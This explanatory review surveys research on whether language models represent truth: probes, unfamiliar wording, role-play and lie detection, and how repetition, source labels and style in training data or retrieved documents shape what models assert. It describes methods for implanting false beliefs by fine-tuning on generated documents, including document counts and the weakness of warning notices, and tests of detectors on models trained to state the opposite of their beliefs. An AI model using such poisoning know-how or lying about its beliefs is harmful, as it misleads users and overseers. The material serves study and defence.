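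Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work a model has to do to judge a statement. The easiest statements required recalling one or two facts about cities. Harder ones claimed that a certain number of cities on a list were in a given country, and others gave the result of a calculation with one, two or three operations. The false results were off by no more than 10, so that they would not be obviously wrong.

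Probes trained on single facts transferred well to negated facts and to pairs of facts, but poorly to counting over longer lists. Training on a slightly harder task did not help. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can check each city, had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained directly on lists of five reached 0.82, so the model did encode some information about the answer, but in a different direction. In arithmetic, probes trained on problems with two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three.

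These failures may not mean that the model represents truth badly. It cannot mark a result as correct before working it out, and an 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to do a three-step sum without writing down the steps. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions themselves. Longer statements were also harder by design, and the probes used only the last token.

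One of their results is difficult to explain by familiarity or association. At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-step sums averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the three tasks that required recalling facts about cities. Sums contain no place names, so the probe could not have learned which names are familiar. One of the three tasks used negated statements, on which a probe for association would have scored far below chance. The shared signal may be whether a statement agrees with what the model itself would answer, which is close to what people mean by a belief.

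The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues preceded each statement with a question about whether it was correct, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Probes trained on sums then transferred even better to city facts, with an average AUROC of 1.0 for one-step sums. The model may assess truth more consistently when the prompt includes such a question.

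In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found similar variation across standard benchmarks. They computed separate directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. In five small models, no two directions had a similarity above about 0.31, and most were below 0.17, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The science direction improved the choice of answers to biology and history questions for most models, but it lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 percentage points on a test of choosing natural sentence endings. This drop doesn't count against it as a truth signal, because the most natural ending to a story is not a matter of fact.

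### Unfamiliar wording

If a model represents truth, rewording a statement without changing its meaning should make little difference. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They added typing errors and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order used by Yoda in Star Wars, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the results were by their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher for text that is harder for the model to predict.

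Most earlier tests trained a probe on ordinary sentences and applied it to unusual ones, so a probe could fail just because it had learned the wrong direction. Haller and colleagues instead trained new probes on each altered set. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. It fell about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly in their original wording. The decline appeared across four data sets, with two kinds of probe, and when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true.

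This shows that the difference between true and false is clearest when the wording is familiar, not that the probes mistook familiar statements for true ones. Some of the decline may also occur because the model fails to understand the sentence. A typo in a city's name, for example, can hide which city the sentence is about, leaving the model with nothing to judge. Translation reduced the AUROC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so the predictability of the text does not fully explain the decline.

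Negation hardly affected the nonlinear probe in this study. But the probe was trained from scratch on the negated statements, so the result shows only that true and false negated statements can be separated. It doesn't show that they separate in the same direction as plain statements.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. With the nonlinear probe, AUROC fell fastest with rising perplexity in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and slowest in Gemma-3 4B. But when the researchers asked the Llama models directly, the larger ones were slightly more robust, so the probe may account for part of the apparent harm from scale. Familiar topics were not always more robust either. US history questions had low perplexity, but the separation between true and false shrank quickly as perplexity rose. It shrank little for electrical engineering, a less familiar topic.

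### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two labels has to classify every statement as true or false, including statements about things the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third label, "neither", for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

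Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe examines every token instead of only the last. It learns which tokens best distinguish true statements from all others, does the same for false and "neither" statements, and combines the three scores into probabilities. A calibration step then lets it return several labels when it is uncertain. The researchers added a similar step to older two-way probes so that these could also return "neither", but the older probes still often labelled invented statements as true or false with high confidence. The new probe did better, including on topics it had not been trained on.

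The directions for truth and falsehood were also not exact opposites, contrary to the assumption behind the difference-of-means formula. Together they spanned about 1.93 effective dimensions, whereas exact opposites would span one. A low score on a truth direction may therefore mean that a model has no information about a claim, not that it represents the claim as false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted activations along each probe's direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random word of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.44 for the new probe and 0.16 for the difference-of-means probe. Another older probe reached 0.41 although it transferred poorly between topics, so a direction can influence a model's answers without being a general signal for truth.

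Since every "neither" statement contained made-up names, the third signal could simply mean that the model has not seen those names before. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding statements from well-known fiction, which are familiar but not true of the real world, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Across 16 models and the same kinds of topic, the fictional statements formed a distinct cluster in activation space, while the statements with invented names lay closer to ordinary true and false ones.

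If the activations reflected only familiarity, the fictional statements should have been closer to the factual ones than the invented statements were. Style doesn't explain the pattern well either. Fictional names have unusual letter combinations, but the activations differed least on the topic where those combinations differed most from the ones in factual statements. The models probably represent the kind of context a statement comes from, such as fiction, as well as whether they have seen its names.

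Dies and colleagues then tested how easily the boundary around true statements moves. They retrained the probe with either the invented or the fictional statements relabelled as true, and counted how many true statements it no longer classified as true. As a control, they relabelled random numbers as true. In a separate test, they put 100 invented or fictional statements into the prompt and asked the model about each true statement. The table gives the percentage of true statements that lost their "true" classification.

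| Topic | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Probe, random numbers | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Medicines | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Word meanings | 32.7 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

Invented statements caused the most losses in every comparison, but the size of the effect varied greatly. For cities, relabelling them did little more damage than relabelling random numbers. For word meanings the effect was large, perhaps because a model has trouble distinguishing a made-up word from a rare real one such as "nosegay". The probing test changes only the labels, so it measures how close the groups are, not whether a model would change its answers. The prompting test does measure answers, but its baseline had no added statements, so some of the losses may come from putting any hundred odd sentences before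 a question.

### Whether activations contain more than the answers

If models carried a strong truth signal that they failed to use, a probe should be able to correct many of their mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues report large gains from choosing between candidate answers with a direction computed from 50 questions with known answers. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 28.7 to 80.4 percent. On science questions, the gains across five models ranged from about 10 to 32 percentage points.

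The comparison favours the probe because it used 50 labelled examples and the model's own choice used none. A direction fitted to those examples could also reflect how correct answers in that benchmark are usually phrased. Training a classifier on only the wording of the same examples would help settle this. The probe's accuracy advantage disappeared when models wrote their own answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using the direction to choose among five generated answers gave 35.3 percent accuracy, slightly below the 36.0 percent for the model's usual answer. A perfect choice among the five would have given 46.7 percent.

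Bao and colleagues had more success on TriviaQA with a probe trained on simple facts. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, of which 55.3 percent were correct. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of the answers, and 64.1 percent of those were correct. It therefore rejected about 35 percent of the wrong answers and 7 percent of the right ones, which would make it useful as a filter even though it let through most of the errors.

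A probe can also predict errors by recognising difficult questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions based on features of the prompt, including the question's category. Small models answered 62 percent of questions correctly in one category and under 20 percent in another, so category alone helps predict errors. Adding the models' activations to the prompt features improved the accuracy of the predictions by 2.4 percentage points overall and reduced it by 2.5 points on obscure questions. Both changes were within the range of chance variation.

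*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a stronger baseline built from the models' outputs. Adding activations to this baseline raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by only 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004, but there was little room for improvement because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.

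Economic statistics are an exception. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model fitted to a language model's activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But the activations for a region may reflect its size, location and general wealth, and the linear model could use these to estimate a figure that the language model never learned. Activations can therefore help estimate a statistic without containing a judgment about whether a particular claim is true.

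### Role-play and deception

Researchers can test truth probes by having a model play a character who believes falsehoods, so that its output conflicts with the facts. Sturgeon and colleagues found that assigning a character through the prompt had little effect on truth probes. But in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed. They failed particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers given by the same character. Comparisons across characters are easier, because a probe can succeed by recognising the role-play instead of the falsehood.

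Most of these studies use fairly small models, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. When Cooney prompted the models to lie, all the detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. On these models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the check had favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

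### Truth and consensus

Consensus is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. Nearly all the statements in these studies come from reference works or school-level knowledge, where the accepted answer is also the right one. Tests with negation, new topics and wording-only baselines cannot separate consensus from truth, because a model could represent what people generally accept and also handle negation correctly.

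TruthfulQA is a closer test, because its questions target popular errors. If the direction for ordinary science questions marked truth rather than popular belief, it should also pick out the right answers there. Armstrong and colleagues found that this direction raised accuracy by only 5 to 13 percentage points in three small models, from baselines of 31 to 39 percent. A direction computed from TruthfulQA itself raised accuracy by 38 to 45 points. The activations therefore contain information that separates misconceptions from their corrections, but most of it lies outside the direction that works for ordinary facts. Even the TruthfulQA direction may not track truth, because many websites correct well-known myths and the corrections have a recognisable style.

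A more decisive test is to train a model on invented claims, which nobody has corrected, and then check whether a truth probe classifies them as true.

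## How repetition and source labels in training data shape what a model asserts

Researchers who train a model on false claims they wrote themselves can choose how often a claim appears, who makes it and whether anything contradicts it. The earliest evidence on repetition, however, came from models that other people had already trained on web text.

### Frequent facts and popular mistakes

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55 percent of those with around ten thousand. When the researchers deleted relevant documents and retrained a smaller model, its accuracy on the affected questions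 fell, so the relationship is at least partly causal.

This shows that models need repetition to learn a fact, but that could be true whether a model tracks truth or only counts repetitions. Kandpal's team estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on rare facts from memory alone, and found that letting models retrieve documents reduced the problem. Many chatbots now search the web, but their answers without searching still depend on how often a fact appeared in training.

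In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans designed TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer incorrectly because of a popular misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of them, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models generally did worse, apparently because they were better at imitating human mistakes.

That trend is now mainly of historical interest, because it came from models with little of the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Small models still scored low without a probe's help in the tests by Armstrong and colleagues. High scores are harder to interpret than they were, because the questions and answers have been online for years and newer models may have learned them in training.

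### Raising the proportion of false text

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested what happens when false text becomes more common. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 simple facts. Each fact had one plausible false alternative, such as that the tiger, rather than the cheetah, is the fastest animal. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, academic papers, forums and social media.

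When 10 percent of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 percent when half were false, and to more than 55 percent when 90 or 100 percent were. The paper's abstract also reports more than 55 percent for the condition where half were false, but its detailed results contradict this.

Typically, another 25 to 35 percent of answers matched neither alternative. Among the remaining answers, roughly 7 to 14 percent were false when a tenth of the new text was false, and 36 to 51 percent were false when half of it was. The models therefore came close to reproducing the proportions in the new text, even though they should have learned the facts in pretraining. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones.

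The changes often came in jumps. When all the text was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or around a million tokens at the paper's batch size.

Churina and colleagues conclude that training can replace specific facts without damaging overall performance, but their results partly contradict this. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell sharply. Later in training, the models' explanations of their false answers became repetitive and fragmented. TruthfulQA scores mostly stayed stable, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed the new errors.

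The researchers also tried to undo the change by copying activations from the original model into the retrained one, which restored up to 56.8 percent of the altered preferences. But the copied activations carry knowledge from the original model, so this doesn't show that the retrained model still stored the correct answer.

The training text contained only the tested facts. In a normal update, text about any one fact would be a tiny part of the training data, and the experiment does not show how much false text it would then take to change an answer.

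### Learning which labels are reliable

In *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model can learn that some kinds of text are more reliable and then learn more from them, rather than only counting claims and giving every text equal weight. Krasheninnikov illustrates the question in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* with a Wikipedia page stating that "bgn" means Charles Darwin and a post on the message board 4chan stating that "qwe" means Marie Curie. A person might accept the Wikipedia claim more readily.

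The experiment replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings such as "xyz", then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

In the first stage, the model saw questions and answers about the people, such as when xyz was born. It also saw separate definitions, each of which began with one of two labels and stated who a string stood for. The labels were random strings too, so they meant nothing to the model at first. Definitions with one label always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the other always named the wrong person. There were about 1,000 people for each label.

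In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new strings, about 400 with each label, but no questions about them. All the definitions were correct. The researchers then asked about the people the new strings stood for, and the model did better when a string's definition had the reliable label.

The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions with different random strings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show its size only in graphs. The difference was substantially larger when they asked directly for the name of the person a string stood for.

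Every definition in the second stage was correct, so the model learned less from some true statements because of their label. It relied on a credibility cue, which was reasonable because it had no other evidence about the new strings.

The labels could also outweigh other evidence. In a variation, the researchers changed how often the labels were accurate in the first stage. The model ignored labels that were accurate half the time. When they were accurate 95 percent of the time, it absorbed false definitions with the good label more than true definitions with the bad one, even though the training data included questions and answers that contradicted those false definitions.

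The effect also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in larger versions of GPT-Neo, an older model, in a small language model trained from scratch and in an image classifier. On a harder set of questions about books and films, however, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it, and results for T5, a model with a different design, were unclear. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) notes that Berglund and colleagues reported a similar preference for reliable sources in 2023. It suggests that models infer a source's reliability from how well its claims fit the other training examples.

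### Why a label might change what a model learns

The simplest explanation is that the model learned to read one label as "is" and the other as "is not". To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used those words as the labels. The model then did better on the "is" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where a person lived. Krasheninnikov adds that the model knowing what a label means does not explain why the label should change how much the model learns from a text.

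Alternatively, the model may store both kinds of definition but retrieve only the reliable ones. If it did this by checking the label when answering, a probe might be able to read the label from its activations. The probe could not read the label, even though the model showed the effect.

A third explanation is based on how training changes the model's parameters. Each example pushes them in a direction that would reduce the model's loss on that example. If a definition and the questions about it push in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage, new definitions with the reliable label were better aligned with their questions, even before the model had trained on them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this alignment is part of the mechanism but do not know what causes it.

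### Style and agreement with the majority

Ordinary pretraining text rarely has such labels. As *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, models receive documents from many sources mixed together, without information about where they came from. Models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by style.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that the style of a text affects what a model learns from it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and five texts in another style gave conflicting facts. They then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to each style's version of a fact. If the model had no preference between the styles, this would be about 50 percent of the time.

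| Comparison | Percentage of facts on which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7 |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1 |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3 |

When the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper version 64.8 percent of the time, so it was not just favouring text that resembled the test sentences. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.2 percent for a Chinese model of similar size from DeepSeek. Among Pythia models, the preference grew with model size.

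Li and colleagues propose that models favour features that tend to accompany agreement with the rest of the training data. They tested this by attributing biographies to invented newspapers. For some people, nine other biographies supported one newspaper's version and only one supported its rival's. For the rest, the model saw only the two newspapers' conflicting accounts, and it favoured the newspaper that had been in the majority elsewhere. When the newspapers had equal support elsewhere, the model had almost no preference.

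The model also learned to use a cue other than a name when it distinguished issues of one newspaper by whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The same method changed preferences the model already had. Equal support for newspapers and novels erased its preference for newspaper style, and nine-to-one support for novels reversed it.

This suggests that repetition can make a source more influential as well as make a claim more familiar. The same program wrote all the supporting biographies from the same facts, so they were not independent corroboration. Agreement with them still increased the newspaper's influence on other subjects. Someone who filled the web with text agreeing with a favoured outlet might increase that outlet's influence in the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about widespread conspiracy theories, but neither team tested these effects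 in full-scale pretraining.

### Making a model believe something false

The experiments so far mostly measured short answers. A model that gives a false answer might only be repeating a phrase, without using the claim in any other context. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore measured what they call belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They used three measures:

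- Generality is whether the model applies the claim to tasks that don't mention it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the claim survives scrutiny, such as an instruction to reason from first principles or a four-turn argument with another model.
- The third measure is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

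The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B separately on each of 24 false claims. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, and had another language model turn the description into varied documents such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

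The claims varied in plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and others were false but believable claims about earlier events. "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

For most claims outside the egregious group, the training worked on all three measures. The models used the false claims in related tasks and usually defended them in arguments. They believed the claims only slightly less when told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. More reasoning did not weaken the belief either, and Qwen3-32B rarely changed its position while reasoning, even when the researchers told it to look for contradictions.

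For comparison, the researchers put the false claim in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The model applied the claim widely but often abandoned it when challenged. Direct edits to the model's weights worked poorly on most tests.

Across open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false claims stayed level or increased with model size.

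### What the truth probes detected

These experiments also provide the test the studies of truth probes lacked. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. For most of them, the probe classified the false claim as true and the correct version as false. The facts had not changed, so the signal the probe read had followed the training text.

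Putting the claim in the system prompt produced a similar reversal, even though models given the claim this way often abandoned it under pressure. A probe can therefore indicate that a model currently treats a claim as true, but not how easily the model would abandon it.

In a stricter test, researchers looked for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

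The probe's detections do not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the claims in the synthetic documents. Those documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, and the probe may have picked up traces of that language.

### How many documents it takes, and what they need to contain

Belief in a false claim usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible claims was high on direct questions, while egregious claims needed more documents. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted fairly well how successfully training instilled it, accounting for about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most measures.

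Repeating a claim in varied documents worked better than repeating the same text. Training on rewordings of one description was enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but the model applied the claim much more widely after training on many kinds of document. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones. For one egregious claim, belief was 80 percent with 40,000 documents but 50 percent with 2,000 documents over the same number of training steps.

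The 40,000 documents were varied, but they all came from one description, so they did not independently corroborate each other. By the reasoning in the worked example, they should count as one report at most. They also shared a coherent error, which next-word training does little to filter out.

Belief stayed about the same whether Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday wording reduced belief on some tests, but those rewrites also made the documents more generic. Stating the claim clearly and keeping the documents consistent with each other mattered more than how realistic they looked.

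This is consistent with the preference for formal style that Li and colleagues found. They trained their model on equal numbers of texts for two conflicting claims, so a weak preference could tip the model toward one of them. In the synthetic-document experiments, almost all the new text about a claim was on the same side.

### Notices that a document is false

Slocum and colleagues also tried starting every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the warning identified exactly which parts were false.

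The notices reduced the models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. A more conspicuous warning, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", worked no better. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false, but they apparently did not use this ability while training on them.

People seem to respond better to such specific corrections, judging by the meta-analysis of the illusory truth effect by Ye and colleagues.

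A warning did prevent the false belief when the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents and opened each conversation with an instruction to pretend that a false set of facts was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened the belief but did not reliably prevent it.

### Why models can learn labels but ignore warnings

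A difference in training between the two experiments probably explains much of why a meaningless string can make a model learn less from a text when an explicit warning cannot. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained the model on questions whose answers contradicted the unreliable definitions. A model that relied on those definitions would predict the answers badly, so training favored treating the labels differently.

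The new training text contained no such lesson about the warnings. Once a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, it can more easily predict the rest of a document about baking, whether or not the document begins with a warning. It could learn to expect 450°F only after a warning, but the text included few, if any, examples where that distinction would improve its predictions.

The results may also differ less than they seem to, because even the learned labels only reduced how much the model absorbed. In the first stage of that experiment, the unreliable definitions still made the model slightly less accurate than if it had seen no definition at all.

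A reduction of this kind could be hard to see after 40,000 documents. If a warning made each document only a quarter as effective, the whole set would have the effect of 10,000 documents, which was already enough to produce strong belief in plausible claims. Egregious claims needed more documents, so the same reduction would make a visible difference. This would explain why the warnings seemed to work only on egregious claims. Repeating the experiment with 2,000 to 10,000 documents for each plausible claim would show whether warnings also reduce belief in plausible claims.

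The instruction to pretend may also have worked because, as Slocum and colleagues suggest, the model learned the false answers as part of a role, separately from how it normally answers. This fits the idea that models learn to represent different kinds of author. A notice that a document is false marks the text as untrue, but the instruction to pretend also gives the model another way to account for the words it has to predict, as part of a role.

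## How models weigh sources against repetition when documents disagree

The documents a chatbot retrieves may contradict each other, or contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call either case a knowledge conflict. A model can favor the claim from the more reputable source or the claim that appears more often. Earlier studies had found that models tend to follow the majority of documents, but had not separated the number of sources behind a claim from the number of times it appears. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separated the two, using invented facts and sources so that a model's existing knowledge could not determine its answer.

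### Invented facts from invented sources

The facts came from NeoQA, a collection of fictional people, organisations, buildings and other entities, each with attributes such as a date of birth or a headquarters. Schuster and colleagues took 373 of these entities and wrote alternative versions that differed in one attribute, producing 7,440 conflicting pairs. For example, two versions of a woman named Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other.

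Each version appeared as a plain table, so writing style could not affect the result. The alternative values were about as plausible as the originals. When the tables had no sources, the models picked the alternative 48.7 to 53.6 percent of the time.

There were four types of source. Government agencies had names such as "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and newspapers had names such as "Melvidra News Press". Social media users had random usernames such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals had common American names. When asked what type of source a name belonged to, every model was right at least 98 percent of the time.

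The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each model received two conflicting tables, a question about the disputed attribute and two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each letter and rescaled the two to add up to 100 percent. They showed each pair of tables in both orders because many models favour the first or the second table regardless of its content.

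The measure of source preference is the change in probability when the sources appear:

source preference = P(answer, sources named) − P(answer, no sources named)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model favours whichever table comes first and gives that table's answer a probability of 70 percent when neither table has a source. When the first table is attributed to a government registry and the second to a social media user, the probability rises to 78 percent, a source preference of 8 points. The researchers then swap the tables. The registry's answer, now second, gets 30 percent without sources and 42 percent with them, a preference of 12 points. The average is a 10-point preference for the registry. The 78 percent alone would make the model's habit of choosing the first table look like a strong preference for government sources.

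### Institutions, individuals and popularity

All 13 models favoured an answer with any type of source over one labelled "No source available". Eleven favoured answers from government agencies or newspapers over answers from either kind of individual. Across all the models, government ranked first, newspapers second and individuals last. This ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues changed the answer labels, reworded the instructions or removed any mention of sources from the instructions.

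This ranking is reasonable for the questions in the experiment, because a civil registry is a better authority on somebody's date of birth than a stranger on social media, and the models had no other information to judge by. It would be less reasonable as a general rule. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

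All the models also tended to favour the more popular source. The researchers gave some newspapers a circulation of at most 5,000 and others at least 25,000, and gave social media users either fewer than 100 followers or at least 1,000. The preference disappeared when the same numbers appeared as article IDs instead of circulation figures, so the models were not just responding to large numbers. A large following is at best weak evidence that a source is accurate. Personal details such as age, gender and academic titles had only small effects.

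When two values are equally plausible and neither has a source, the only justified answer is that the question can't be answered. When Schuster and colleagues offered that option, most models rarely chose it. The three OLMo-2 models gave it an average probability of 1 percent or less, and Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, 59 percent. Naming the sources barely changed how often most models abstained. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the source types the same way, so the forced choice in the original test was not the only cause of their preferences.

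### Stated and enacted preferences

Schuster and colleagues tested whether developers can find out which sources a model favours by asking it. They named two sources, without showing any tables, and asked each model which was more credible. They compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables for 15 pairs of source types or traits, such as newspapers against individuals or older against younger people. With 13 models, that made 195 comparisons.

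In 139 of these, the stated preference was in the same direction as the enacted one and significantly stronger. In 38, it was significant in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B sided with younger people when choosing between tables but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their enacted ones, so a survey of stated preferences would make them look more alike than they are.

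*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar mismatches with real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. For instance, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between articles. Models also often treated a source differently depending on whether its description gave its age in years or the equivalent founding year.

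### Separating repetition from agreement

The main experiment tested source type against repetition. One table came from a government agency, the most favoured type of source, and the conflicting answer came from social media users, the least favoured. Schuster and colleagues varied how the users' answer appeared and measured how far each variation shifted the source preference from a baseline of one table from one user. The results table gives the average shift in percentage points.

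| How the social media answer appeared | Users named | Copies of the table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate tables from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| One table naming both users | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One user's table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

Two users gave one date and a government agency gave another. Every model favoured the users' date when each user had a separate table, but the models generally stayed with the agency's date when the same two users shared one table. Printing the users' table a second time made the shift toward their date more than five times as large.

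Some difference between those two cases might be justified, because separate tables could mean that each user had looked up the date, while a shared table could mean that one user had relied on the other. But this cannot explain why the models shifted by 30 points when one user's table appeared twice. All of them favoured the repeated answer, even though both copies carried the same username and the second was therefore no more informative than a reprint in the worked example.

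Adding a second user without repeating the table shifted the preference by about 6 points, while repeating the table under the same user shifted it by about 30. Once the table appeared twice, attributing the copies to two different users added only about 4 points. The models responded mostly to how often the text appeared rather than how many sources supported it. Participants in the study by Yousif and colleagues made much the same mistake with articles that all cited one expert.

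The models may have overlooked the usernames, which were long and arbitrary. That would explain why the shared table had so little effect. Schuster and colleagues checked that models could read the tables and recognise each type of source, but not that they detected when two tables had the same author. Even if the models did overlook the names, the result would still be worrying, because a model that doesn't register who wrote what can't discount copies.

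Repetition could outweigh source credibility partly because some models only slightly preferred the more credible source. Gemma-3-4B favoured a government source over a social media user by only 3.4 points, and repeating the user's table shifted the result by 33.2 points. Most models also favoured a repeated table with no source over a single table with one. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither side had a source, so the source labels did reduce its effect to some extent.

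### Telling a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues next added instructions telling the model to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility before deciding. The instructions ended: "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice."

Instructions that mentioned both credibility and repetition moved the models back towards the more credible source. In many cases they had more effect when one user's table appeared twice than when two users each had a table, which is appropriate because two users can be better evidence than one. But in most cases they did not restore the original ranking of sources. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest models in the study. Instructions that mentioned only credibility worked slightly less well. Fine-tuning a model to give the same answer with and without the extra copy was more successful.

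However, the models had little chance to follow such instructions. The study measured the probabilities of the answer letters immediately, so a model could not first write out who had published each table and notice that two tables had the same author. Models that reason before answering might do better. All 13 models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and the study included none of the leading commercial models.

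The tables were also unlike most search results, where copies are usually reworded. Rewording may make copies harder to recognise, but it also means that less of the text repeats exactly. Software could easily remove the duplicates in this experiment before the model saw them. Because the facts were fictional, the models had no prior knowledge to weigh against either answer. The experiment therefore shows which cue models follow when they have nothing else to go on, but it doesn't measure how often repetition would override their prior knowledge.

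### Real news outlets

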